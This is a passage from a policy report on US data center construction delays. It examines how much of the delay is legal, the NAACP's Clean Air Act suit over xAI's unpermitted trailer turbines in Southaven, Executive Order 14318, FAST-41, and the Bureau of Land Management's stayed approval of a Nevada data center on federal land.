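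Of 110 data centers due to open in 2025, 26 percent were late, according to Sightline figures reported by Latitude Media (2026). Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that another 10 percent quietly changed their target dates. For 2026, Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of 140 projects to be late, citing power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. These are the analysts' explanations for a forecast, and the coverage of Sightline's findings does not give a share for each cause.

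Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) reports that about 72 percent of data centers have historically opened on time, and that supply chain problems and labor shortages are the most common causes of delay. David Goldman's August CNN article, *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*, instead attributed to Goldman Sachs the view that getting construction permits approved was the biggest hurdle. That sentence comes in a passage about public opposition and compares permits with outright bans, so it may mean only that permits are a bigger problem than bans.

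Brennan Church, who directs engineering and construction at the data center developer Hut 8, told Utility Dive that projects usually fail on "power, permitting or labor, and sometimes all three". He called electrical equipment the biggest bottleneck, with waits of 40 to more than 60 weeks for some switchgear, which controls and protects circuits. Business Report cites average waits of more than three years for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid.

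Water projects can also delay a site. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indiana utility project that will take about six years, so a data center there may not run at full capacity until 2031. Such projects require pipes and treatment plants as well as water rights and approvals from several agencies, so it is hard to attribute the six years to one cause.

Satellite images are more independent than a developer's account, but even accurate images cannot show why a site is behind schedule, so someone on the ground still has to explain the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes SynMax images that pointed to delays of more than three months, which the companies denied.

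Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis traced individual delays through public filings. The developer of a 50-megawatt building in New Jersey planned to finish in four months but took 10 or 11. Late deliveries added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took far longer than putting up the shell. SemiAnalysis describes no permit problem there.

Their New Mexico case is almost the opposite. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned a campus with two gas-fired power systems. Each system needed a state air permit, and the applicant asked for emission caps just under 250 tons a year, the threshold for a major source. The state found that the two systems could emit as much as 521 and 388 tons of nitrogen oxides, and said it could not enforce caps so close to the limit. It then postponed its decision by three months, to July 2026, and ordered a public hearing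 after receiving about 7,155 comments. In April the applicant dropped the turbines and applied to use much cleaner fuel cells.

The fuel cells also needed a new gas pipeline, which the state land office refused to let cross state land. FERC's staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, and in May FERC began a full review in place of the expedited one. Oracle had told investors to expect customer delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029. With the pipeline that late, an instant air permit would not have opened the campus sooner. The delay was still mostly legal, because the pipeline still needed approvals and a right-of-way.

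### Why the sources disagree

The records of past projects are fairly consistent, with about a quarter to a third missing their dates. Forecasts differ much more, largely because analysts start from different lists. SynMax found nearly 600 projects, with over 30 gigawatts of capacity, that developers claimed would open in 2026, and thought about 10 gigawatts likely. Sightline's list had about 12 gigawatts expected in the United States that year. If 10 gigawatts open, two-thirds of the capacity on SynMax's list will have missed its date, but only about a sixth of the capacity on Sightline's.

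Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that many of the missing projects were never realistic, because they had no financing, equipment orders or grid agreement. Over six months, they changed their forecast for the largest technology companies' data centers by only about 1 percent. They have a stake in defending this forecast, which SemiAnalysis sells, but other analysts also describe speculative projects. Goldman Sachs notes that developers often apply in several regions at once and go ahead only with the best site.

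That habit also hides legal delay. If a developer applies in four counties and builds in the one that approves first, the finished data center shows a short approval time. Developers also choose easier places from the start. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* lists less red tape among the reasons companies plan gigawatt-scale sites in Texas, and Amazon told Willson that it tries to pick sites where it can leave streams and wetlands alone. A waiver may therefore mainly open up more places to build, with little change in speed at the sites developers already use.

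Moving a project to a different site can also replace some required approvals with others. Ben Della Rocca, who helped write a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure, explained in ChinaTalk's *Energy* that building on federal land avoids many state and local land-use permits but adds federal ones.

Data on finished projects can also understate delay because they leave out abandoned ones. Suppose ten developers ask for a rezoning. Six get it within six months and build, and four give up after two years. A dataset of finished sites would show that approval takes at most six months. Legal delay, measured in months, also excludes the other four because they have no opening date to push back. Even the number of abandoned projects is uncertain. Sightline had counted nine cancellations by early 2026, while the financial firm Baird counted 25 in 2025 alone. Data Center Watch counted at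 least 75 projects delayed or canceled in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

### How much of the delay is legal

The evidence suggests that legal delay to data center buildings ranges from none to about two years. There is none where the land is already zoned, no federal permit applies and the building would have to wait for electricity anyway. The upper figure comes from slow projects, which take about four years after buying their land. Construction takes 18 to 24 months of that, leaving a little over two years. Developers also use this time to find customers, financing and power, so approvals can seldom account for all of it.

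The range for **on-site power** is similar, for different reasons. New Mexico first aimed to decide on the air permits about five months after the applications, then extended this to eight months. Both periods are much shorter than the wait for a large gas turbine, so the permit may not delay a developer who orders early. The range's two-year upper end comes from the New Mexico pipeline. Permits would account for more of the wait if developers used fuel cells or other equipment that arrives sooner than turbines.

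**Long power lines** probably face the longest legal delays, though the evidence is thinnest here. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* estimates that a transmission project takes about a decade, but doesn't separate approvals from construction. If the line needs an impact statement, the review typically takes two to four years, and a lawsuit could add about a year and a half if the builder waits for the outcome. The legal delay is therefore roughly two to six years, provided that nothing else, such as financing or land purchases, would have held up the line for as long. A line that stays on private land may need no federal review, but none of these datasets covers the state approvals it would need instead.

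## xAI's gas turbines at Memphis and Southaven

Small, trailer-mounted gas turbines can start generating power within months, unlike large ones, which makes the air permit the slowest step. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran dozens of these small turbines without air permits at two data centers in the Memphis area. The company says it didn't need permits. In October 2026 a federal judge rejected its main argument, but by the end of that month she had not ordered it to shut down any turbines.

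### How xAI built the two sites

In June 2024, the Memphis chamber of commerce unexpectedly announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in the city. The company set up the data center, Colossus, in an industrial park and was running gas turbines there before the end of the year. An exemption allowed it to run them for 364 days without a permit, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. xAI later applied to Shelby County for a permit for 15 turbines, while the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law group, said there were as many as 35. The county's construction permit is dated July 2, 2025, according to a letter to Musk from Congressman Frank Pallone (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reported that xAI removed 20 turbines and got permits for the other 15.

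Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but xAI put its power plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different state regulates air pollution. The dates up to March 2026 below come from two filings in a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization. These are the *Complaint* (2026) and the *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which both draw on emails between xAI's consultants and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality.

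| Date | Event at Southaven |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech buys the site |
| July 25, 2025 | xAI tells the state about its plans |
| July 29, 2025 | The state replies that the first turbines need no permit |
| August 1, 2025 | Three turbines are on site |
| August 22, 2025 | MZX Tech applies for an air permit for a separate, permanent plant |
| Early November 2025 | 18 turbines are powering Colossus 2 |
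| December 2025 | xAI brings in nine more turbines, for a total of 27 |
| March 11, 2026 | The state issues the permit for the permanent plant |
| July 2026 | Regulators count 69 temporary turbines |
| July 2027 | Deadline for removing all the temporary turbines |

The two filings differ on how quickly the first group of turbines arrived. According to the brief, all 18 were on site by the end of August, but emails quoted in the complaint show the consultants still planning on September 10 to bring in the eighteenth. Aerial photographs confirm that 18 were on site by the end of October.

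xAI kept adding turbines after it had the permit for the permanent plant. The total reached 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The July count of 69 was more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged, as Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reported. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and the business now calls itself SpaceXAI.)

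The first 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts. If the later ones are about the same size, all 69 could generate roughly 1.3 gigawatts. SpaceXAI says the permanent plant, still under construction in July 2026, will have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The available figures for the number of chips are projections. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports plans for about 860,000 Nvidia GB300 chips across four buildings, and quotes Musk as expecting around 1.2 million chips of that generation at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026.

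### Whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

The Clean Air Act requires a preconstruction air permit for a large "stationary source" of pollution. Mississippi enforces this through an EPA-approved state plan, which exempts "mobile sources" without defining them. In its two-paragraph letter of July 2025, the state's environmental agency accepted that xAI's turbines were "mobile", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary", because each would leave within twelve months.

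The NAACP argues that xAI's turbines don't meet the federal definition of a mobile source. EPA regulations define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines don't carry anything or drive themselves, so they could only be nonroad engines. But that category excludes any engine covered by the EPA's emission standards for new stationary equipment. Those standards cover gas turbines above a modest size, even on a trailer, and all of xAI's turbines exceed that size. The smallest model weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is almost 100 feet long.

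The NAACP says that neither the Clean Air Act nor the Mississippi plan exempts temporary facilities. The plan instead provides a permit for facilities that stay at a site only temporarily. The NAACP also cites concrete pads, transformers, and gas and water lines as evidence of permanent construction.

The best argument for xAI is that the regulator had told it in writing that it could go ahead. The Justice Department has said that permitting was Mississippi's job and that the state decided no permit was required. If developers can't rely on such a letter, asking an agency first gives them little protection. But the NAACP cites earlier cases in which courts let citizens sue after a state had decided that no permit was necessary, and argues that owners are liable under the Clean Air Act even if they acted in good faith.

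### The lawsuit and the government's attempt to end it

The NAACP gave xAI notice of the suit in February 2026 and filed it on April 14, with lawyers from the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice. The original complaint covers 27 turbines, though some accounts say 57. The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, require the best available pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 for each day of violation. In May it also asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continues.

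xAI made three arguments for dismissal. It said the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional because enforcing federal law is the government's job.

On June 15 the federal government asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that the government's right to intervene in any citizen suit includes a right to end the suit, partly because the penalties would go to the US Treasury. Attached was a declaration from the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who described xAI's model Grok as one of only four proprietary, state-of-the-art models able to support national security work. He said a government version had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Mississippi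 also supported dismissal, and in July the government added the backing of the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, to correct an apparent mistake in its motion, according to Kanu and Wittenberg's *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (2026).

The Justice Department told the court that a judge could not review its reasons. It was claiming the power to end the lawsuit whether or not Grok mattered to the military. If the courts accepted this claim, the executive could protect any favored site from a Clean Air Act citizen suit without changing a rule or issuing a permit. The law firm Crowell & Moring, writing on Mondaq, thought the court was unlikely to accept it.

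US District Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case on October 19 but refused to dismiss it. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her conclusion that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the act. She did not consider the national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

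On October 30, Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss, rejecting all three of its arguments and holding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The case continues, but she had not ruled on the injunction or tested the NAACP's emission figures. By November 30, the government was asking her for permission to appeal that decision, according to Setty (2026) in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

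Mississippi has not withdrawn the exemption. Its environmental agency pointed out that it is not a party to the case, and said the order does not bind it and could still change on appeal. The agency is also pursuing xAI over a different permit. It alleges that the company began construction at two Southaven properties without the stormwater permits that keep mud and chemicals out of streams, according to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*. The turbine exemption did not cover the rest of the site, even though the state's governor supports the project.

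### Pollution and health

The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides, 182 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. For the larger fleet, it estimates more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone, which can trigger asthma attacks. Fine particles raise the risk of heart disease, lung disease and early death, and formaldehyde can cause cancer. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school.

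These totals are the turbines' potential emissions, not measured ones. To support its claim that the plant is by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, the NAACP compares the plant's potential emissions with the 743 tons that the next-largest source actually emitted in a year. The 27 turbines would still rank first if they emitted more than about 43 percent of their potential, which is plausible for a plant powering a data center around the clock.

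Pollution controls also vary among the turbines. The 14 smallest of the first 27 have selective catalytic reduction, which can remove more than 90 percent of nitrogen oxides from exhaust. The larger ones inject water instead, and the NAACP says they may emit ten times as much as they should.

xAI's consultants have modeled the permanent plant, which would emit nearly 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. They projected pollution above the EPA's "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers away. Regulators use these levels to decide which plants need closer study, so exceeding one doesn't mean that the air is unsafe. The NAACP argues that the temporary fleet, with several times the potential emissions, must have a larger effect.

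Local air measurements don't settle the question. The NAACP says that monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years. But the number of high-ozone days in DeSoto County has been rising since 2019, long before the turbines arrived. In July 2026, xAI said its data showed that local air quality "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*. The EPA officially classes DeSoto County as meeting its standards, though that is hard to reconcile with the ozone readings.

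Neither claim shows how much pollution the turbines added. That would require measurements from the exhaust stacks and from air monitors near the site, including some taken before August 2025. A preconstruction permit for a plant this large would have required air monitoring, so the lack of a permit is one reason the evidence is weak. In the complaint, NAACP members who live nearby describe noise and lost sleep, and say they spend less time outdoors because they fear for their health.

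### Federal rule changes

While the case continued, the EPA was changing several rules that affect sites like Southaven. The table gives their status in mid-October 2026.

| Change | What it does | Status | Would it have let xAI skip the permit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary turbines, January 2026 | Simplifies emission standards for turbines that stay up to 24 months | Final | Disputed |
| Start of construction, May 2026 | Lets builders put up parts that emit nothing before they get a major air permit | Proposed | No |
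| Plants off the public grid, July 2026 | Exempts them from the Acid Rain Program | In effect as guidance | No |
| Minor permits, July 2026 | Lets states issue them without public notice | Proposed | No |

The new temporary turbine category covers small and medium turbines, and owners can comply mainly by keeping the manufacturer's certification on file. National Law Review describes this as relief from the emission standards and related preconstruction permitting. The NAACP draws the opposite conclusion from the same rule, in which the EPA wrote that it has historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. Judge Brown's October ruling supports the NAACP's reading, at least in Mississippi. A developer elsewhere who relied on the new category alone would take a considerable legal risk.

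The EPA currently bars builders from starting work before they have a permit, even on foundations and pipes. The agency offered some flexibility in guidance in September 2025, and on May 11, 2026, it proposed a rule that would let builders put up foundations, utility lines and building shells while they wait, but not turbines. If the EPA finalizes the rule, it will apply immediately where the agency runs the permitting program and in some states that have adopted the federal regulations. Other states would have to wait for the EPA to update their authority.

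Under the proposal, developers would build "at their own risk". If the state refused the permit or required a different design, they might have to change or remove what they had built. German law also allows some early construction at the builder's risk. The risk to the public is that officials may find it harder to refuse a plant once its foundations and buildings are in place. Jones (2026), in *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*, notes that a project may feel further along to its neighbors before the most important air decisions are made. xAI took a larger risk than the proposal would allow, because it also installed and ran the turbines.

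The July 27 guidance applies to "islanded" plants, which supply data centers without a connection to the public grid. It addresses only the Acid Rain Program, so these plants may still need a preconstruction permit and must follow state and local rules.

The EPA's July proposal would no longer require states to notify the public and invite comments before issuing a minor air permit. This could help developers who keep a plant's potential emissions just under the major threshold. The first Southaven fleet could emit almost seven times the 250-ton threshold for nitrogen oxides, so it would have needed strict emissions limits to qualify for a minor permit.

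### How much time xAI gained

The fairest comparison is with a hypothetical builder that has the same land and trailer-mounted turbines but waits for a permit. Mississippi took 201 days to approve xAI's permanent plant. If the builder had applied on August 22, 2025, as xAI did, and waited 201 days, it could have started installing turbines on March 11, 2026. xAI had its first turbines on site by August 1, 2025, more than seven months earlier. If the builder had applied on July 25, when xAI first wrote to the state, the difference would have been a little over six months.

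xAI gained roughly six to seven months at Southaven. The figure could be higher, because a permit would probably have required better pollution controls on the larger turbines, and installing those controls takes time. In December 2025 the consultants said that nine new turbines would not run until their controls were ready, and in early January some of the controls were still incomplete. The figure could be lower if a careful builder would have applied for the permit before buying the land.

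The gain is harder to estimate for the first Colossus. xAI was running turbines there by the end of 2024, at least six months before it received its permit in July 2025. But it might have received the permit sooner if it had applied as soon as it chose the site.

The EPA's May proposal would have saved only part of this time. xAI took about three months to go from its first turbines to having 18 running. A builder who had already finished the pads, pipes and wiring could have shortened that stage, but would still have needed the permit before installing a turbine.

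Late equipment held up the permanent plant more than permitting did. The plant had its permit in March 2026, but in October Mississippi Today reported that the state had given some temporary turbines five more months because the permanent ones were late. An instant permit would probably not have opened the plant much sooner. The exemption let xAI run the data center in the meantime. SpaceX disclosed an investment of nearly $3 billion in gas turbines in the filing for its stock market listing, according to Gizmodo, and has since begun making turbine blades itself to speed up production.

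The risk of penalties did little to slow the company. A full year of violations would cost about $45 million at the maximum daily rate if the court counted one violation a day, while xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven. The court could count several violations a day, but an injunction would probably hurt the company more because it could cut off power to the computers. The NAACP filed its lawsuit more than eight months after the first turbines arrived, and its request for an injunction was still undecided almost six months later. If an appeal delays the case further, xAI may have removed the last temporary turbine before a judge rules on the injunction.

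## Executive Order 14318 and the first data center approved on federal land

xAI gained its months at Southaven through one short letter from a state regulator. President Trump has tried to speed up data centers across the country with Executive Order 14318, which he signed on July 23, 2025. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can change how they use powers that Congress has already given them, but it can't create new ones, so it matters most where a federal agency controls the decision. The clearest example is land that the federal government owns. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), part of the Interior Department, approved a data center on federal public land for the first time, near Boulder City, Nevada. An appeals board inside the same department halted the project about ten weeks later.

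### Which projects qualify, and for what

The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, such as training or running models. It also covers the things these facilities depend on, including power lines, gas pipelines, turbines, nuclear and coal equipment, computer chips, and the factories that make them. A project of either kind qualifies if it meets one of four tests:

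- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Every data center project passes the second test by definition, so the others matter mainly for factories, power plants and equipment. The last test has no criteria, so a cabinet secretary can add a chip plant or pipeline that fails the rest.

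Two provisions of the order are meant to reduce the number of full NEPA reviews. The first gave agencies ten days to list existing categorical exclusions that could help qualifying projects, and told the Council on Environmental Quality to work with them on new ones. The second concerns federal loans and grants, which NEPA does not cover if the agency has too little control over how the recipient uses the money. The order presumes that an agency lacks such control when it provides less than half of a project's funding. In theory, a developer could borrow $4.9 billion from the government for a $10 billion campus without triggering a review. But NEPA's test is how much control the agency has, and the statute sets no percentage, so opponents could still argue in court that the terms of the loan gave the agency enough control to require one.

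The order also deals with permits:

- **FAST-41.** The Permitting Council, the federal body that runs this program, may bring in qualifying projects. It coordinates the federal approvals for large projects and publishes their timetable.
- **Endangered species.** Agencies must consult the government's wildlife services in advance about construction work common to many sites over the next ten years, so that each project doesn't start from the beginning.
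- **Wetlands.** The Army had 180 days to consider whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit.
- **Pollution rules.** The EPA must revise its air, water and waste rules to speed up permits, and identify contaminated sites that developers could reuse.

The Interior and Energy departments must offer sites on their land, and the Defense Department may lease land on its bases through competitive bidding.

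### What it replaced and what it cannot change

Trump's order revoked Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on January 14, 2025, in his last week in office. Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House work on the earlier order, told ChinaTalk that its main part was a faster way to build AI data centers on land owned by the Defense and Energy departments. Trump kept that idea and extended it to the Interior Department's land, which covers a much larger area.

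The orders differ most on electricity. Biden's required clean energy and allowed natural gas only with carbon capture, which Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said companies could not deploy in time. Trump's has no such requirement and explicitly supports gas and coal equipment. Biden also told the Energy Department to share information about unbuilt power projects that already had approval to connect to the grid, and to press utilities to reform their connection process. Trump's order has no equivalent, which may be a real loss for developers, since many wait longer for power than for permits.

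Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so it leaves every statute in place. A large gas plant still needs a preconstruction air permit, and an agency that leases land for a campus must comply with NEPA. States still issue most air permits, and counties decide zoning on private land.

The order cannot stop opponents from suing either. It creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer cannot sue an agency for ignoring it and can only complain to the White House. A developer can sue, however, if an agency misses a NEPA deadline set by Congress.

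### What the order had produced by late 2026

Agencies responded to most of the provisions, but few of their responses removed a legal step. Several entries in the table come from a survey on Mondaq that runs to May 2026.

| Provision | Result | Legal step removed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial support | None in Mondaq's survey | NEPA review of the funding, if the presumption holds |
| Categorical exclusions | General guidance from the Council on Environmental Quality, April 2026 | Full NEPA study, where an exclusion fits |
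| FAST-41 | First data center admitted, April 2026 | None |
| Air permits | Proposed EPA rule on early construction, May 2026 | None until final |
| Contaminated sites | EPA guidance, January 2026 | None |
| Advance species consultation | None in Mondaq's survey | None |
| Wetlands permits | Data centers explicitly eligible for streamlined permits | Individual permit and public comment, where eligible |
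| Energy Department land | Four sites selected, with bids sought for three | Usually local zoning |
| Military land | Air Force sought bids for about 3,100 acres on five bases, October 2025 | Usually local zoning |
| Interior Department land | One data center approved, then the approval withdrawn | Usually local zoning |

The order's wetlands change is probably the most useful to developers, though the Supreme Court's 2023 wetlands ruling had already removed the permit requirement for many sites.

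Agencies can defend a categorical exclusion more easily for a short access road or power line than for a gigawatt campus, which may well have significant environmental effects. An agency that used an exclusion to cover the whole campus would give opponents a good argument in court.

The Energy Department announced its four sites on July 24, 2025, one day after Trump signed the order, so it must have started choosing them earlier. It then sought proposals for the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Progress since then looks slower. An Arizona Daily Star opinion piece published after the November 2026 elections, *Voters rejected data centers. Washington should listen*, still described the four sites as places for "potential" private development.

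### The first data center in FAST-41

On April 2, 2026, the Permitting Council admitted its first data center, QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5, to FAST-41. The project would add two buildings to a four-building campus in Chester, Virginia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026). Construction should begin by January 2028 if the federal approvals arrive on schedule.

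Construction is scheduled to start about 21 months after the Council admitted the project. The median data center in SynMax's data took about 18 months to build, so the wait before construction may be longer than construction itself. If QTS builds at the median pace, the new buildings would open in mid-2029. The schedule doesn't show how much of the wait is legal delay, since QTS might need that time anyway to arrange power or find customers.

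FAST-41 is voluntary and doesn't change any environmental or permitting requirements. It brings 13 federal agencies into one process with a single public schedule. This can help when one agency is waiting for another, or when nobody has noticed that a review has stalled.

The Permitting Council reports that projects in the program reach a record of decision nearly 18 months sooner than comparable projects outside it. A record of decision announces an agency's choice after an environmental impact statement and marks the end of the federal review, so the figure does not show that the projects opened 18 months sooner. The figure also may not apply to a data center that needs only a shorter review.

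The program also may not have caused the whole difference. Sponsors choose whether to apply, and those who do may have better plans or more money. Federal reviews have also become faster in general. The median impact statement finished in 2024 took about 17 months less than the median one finished in 2019. If the Council compared recent FAST-41 projects with older ones outside the program, this trend alone could explain nearly all of the gap.

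The median time for a full environmental impact statement was 2.2 years in 2024, so cutting 18 months would leave about 8 months. Agencies have rarely finished one within a year, so a typical project that joins now would probably save much less than 18 months. The Council's figure is more believable for very large projects that would otherwise spend four or five years in review.

Emily Domenech, the Council's director, said in February 2026 that the Council had cut the time per project by 25 percent by treating a power plant, its transmission line and the data center they serve as one project (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process*, 2026). The Council planned to use this approach for a geothermal data center project in California. This is plausible, because reviews finish sooner when they run at the same time than when they run in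 sequence. But the 25 percent is her own figure, and the project would open sooner only if the reviews were on its critical path. Domenech also asked Congress to limit lawsuits, which the Council has no power to do.

### What a developer gains and loses on federal land

The Constitution gives Congress control over federal property, so federal decisions about its use override conflicting local ones. A county that can refuse to rezone a farm usually has no such power over the federal parcel next to it.

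State environmental law is harder to avoid. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that California could not control land use in a national forest, but allowed the state to require an environmental permit for a mine there. So a gas plant on federal land would normally still need a state air permit.

The developer also takes on new federal obligations. Granting a right-of-way, which is permission to build on BLM land, is a federal decision and therefore subject to NEPA. BLM may also have to amend the plan that governs the surrounding area, and the amendment needs its own NEPA review and public participation, according to Mondaq.

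| Requirement | Private land | BLM land |
|---|---|---|
| Local zoning | Applies | Usually doesn't apply |
| NEPA review | Only if the project involves a major federal decision | Applies to the right-of-way |
| Endangered species consultation | Only if a federal agency must approve something | Applies if the project may affect a listed species |
| State air and water permits | Apply | Normally apply |
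| Usual place for a first challenge | State court | Interior Department appeals board or federal court |

Federal land is usually a worse choice for a developer who has suitable private land already zoned for data centers, because it adds a federal review and the developer has no local zoning obstacle to avoid. Federal land makes more sense after a county or city has refused a project, because even a two-year federal review is faster than waiting for the local government to grant an approval it won't give.

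Law Street Media's *Reporters Probe Trump's Plan for Data Centers on Public Lands* reports that much of BLM's land is remote and lacks electricity and water, and that developers pursue it partly to avoid local opposition. The administration wants faster reviews, but it has also halved BLM's staff, which could slow them down.

Developers have nonetheless proposed at least 17 data center campuses on public lands in six western states, according to an October 2026 count from BLM records by the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group (CNA, *At least 17 data center campuses proposed on US public lands*). The applications covered more than 24,000 acres, including power lines, pipelines and other related projects.

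### How Townsite got its approval

Townsite Solar 2, the company behind the Nevada project, is a subsidiary of Skylar Capital Management, a Houston hedge fund firm. In September 2023, after holding one online public meeting and preparing an environmental assessment, BLM gave the company permission to build a small solar farm with batteries on federal land in the Eldorado Valley. According to the environmental groups' appeal, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026), nothing happened on the site for about two years after that.

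The company then proposed data centers on two neighboring parcels at once, one owned by Boulder City and the other the federal solar site. The company told KTNV for *First data center proposed on US public land sparks a small-town fight* that it sent plans to the city and BLM together in January 2025. The environmental groups date the amended federal application to November 2025. Both dates could be right if the company submitted its first plans before the formal application.

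Boulder City considered its half of the proposal in public, and on May 20, 2026, its planning commission voted 6 to 1 against moving the project forward. BLM approved the federal site on June 26, and on July 7 the city announced that the company had withdrawn its request for city land. These dates come from a letter to BLM by the local congresswoman, Dina Titus (2026). The company already had federal approval when the city announced the withdrawal, although in some later accounts, including the Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers are coming for federal land* (2026), it gave up on the city first and then turned to BLM.

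The public had some notice of the federal site, because Las Vegas Weekly's *Boulder City residents rally against data center* had mentioned adjacent federal land as the company's fallback if the city council refused. But BLM invited no public comment on the change from solar farm to data center, and the city says BLM never contacted it.

BLM approved the change with a Determination of NEPA Adequacy. This is a checklist on which officials record that an earlier review already covers a new proposal. They concluded that the data center was "essentially like" the solar farm, noting that the same parent company would run it in the same place, as an industrial use, with the same roads. The two projects had much less in common in other respects:

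| | Solar farm, approved 2023 | Data center, approved 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Produces up to 19 megawatts | Designed for 167 megawatts |
| Battery storage | Up to 35 megawatts | 70 megawatts |
| Construction time | 12 months | 18 months |
| Water for construction | 25 acre-feet | Over 560 acre-feet |
| Water for operation | 2 to 3 acre-feet a year | About 2.2 acre-feet a year |

The environmental groups' estimate of 560 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons) assumes that builders use the maximum of 500,000 gallons every day for a year, so the true figure could be lower. BLM had a fair point about operating water, which falls within the solar farm's estimate except for a one-time filling of the cooling system. The comparison is much harder to defend on electricity. The city told the appeals board that the data center would use three times as much power as all of Boulder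 City and would connect at the same substation.

Executive Order 14318 did not create this shortcut, as its text contains nothing about reusing an old review for a different project. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) nevertheless cited the order in its announcement, *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* (2026), and described the approval as support for faster data center permitting. In The Spokesman-Review's *A legal shortcut greenlit a data center on public land*, Mike Ford, who worked at BLM for 25 years, called it "an extraordinary and liberal interpretation" of the rules.

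Boulder City would also have lost rent if the data center were built on federal land. The city had expected about $2.3 million a year in rent and taxes if the company leased city land. The last publicly disclosed federal rent for the solar plot, from 2023, was $1,207.67, though BLM might charge a working data center more.

### The appeals and the stay

Boulder City's council voted unanimously to appeal, and the city filed on July 23. It argued that BLM had avoided a proper NEPA review and failed to consult local government as federal land law requires. It also claimed that its own zoning applied. That zoning designates the area for energy projects and doesn't permit data centers, according to Boise State Public Radio's *This city said no to data centers, but the feds approved* (2026).

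News reports conflict on whether the site is inside Boulder City. Some place it outside the boundary, but the environmental groups place it within the city limits. The company has acknowledged that the city annexed the site in 2023, which makes the city's account more credible. But annexation alone doesn't give a city power over federal land.

The Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club filed an appeal a few days after the city did. Both appeals went to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges inside the Interior Department. Opponents of a BLM decision can appeal there before going to federal court, or instead of doing so.

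On September 1 the Board granted the environmental groups a stay, which suspended the approval while the Board considered the appeals. Administrative Judge David Gunter found that the groups would probably win, because a data center is not "substantially the same" as a solar farm. He also found that construction would do lasting harm to people who used the site, while the company would suffer only a temporary financial loss. Solis (2026), in *Judge halts data center construction on public land*, reported that the Board put both appeals on an expedited schedule.

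The government's argument about AI did not prevent the pause. Gunter accepted that data centers had "significant practical and economic importance" for the country. But neither BLM nor the company had shown that this one was important to the national buildout, according to The Nevada Independent's *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center* (2026). A site with a military customer or a large share of the country's computing power might have had a better case.

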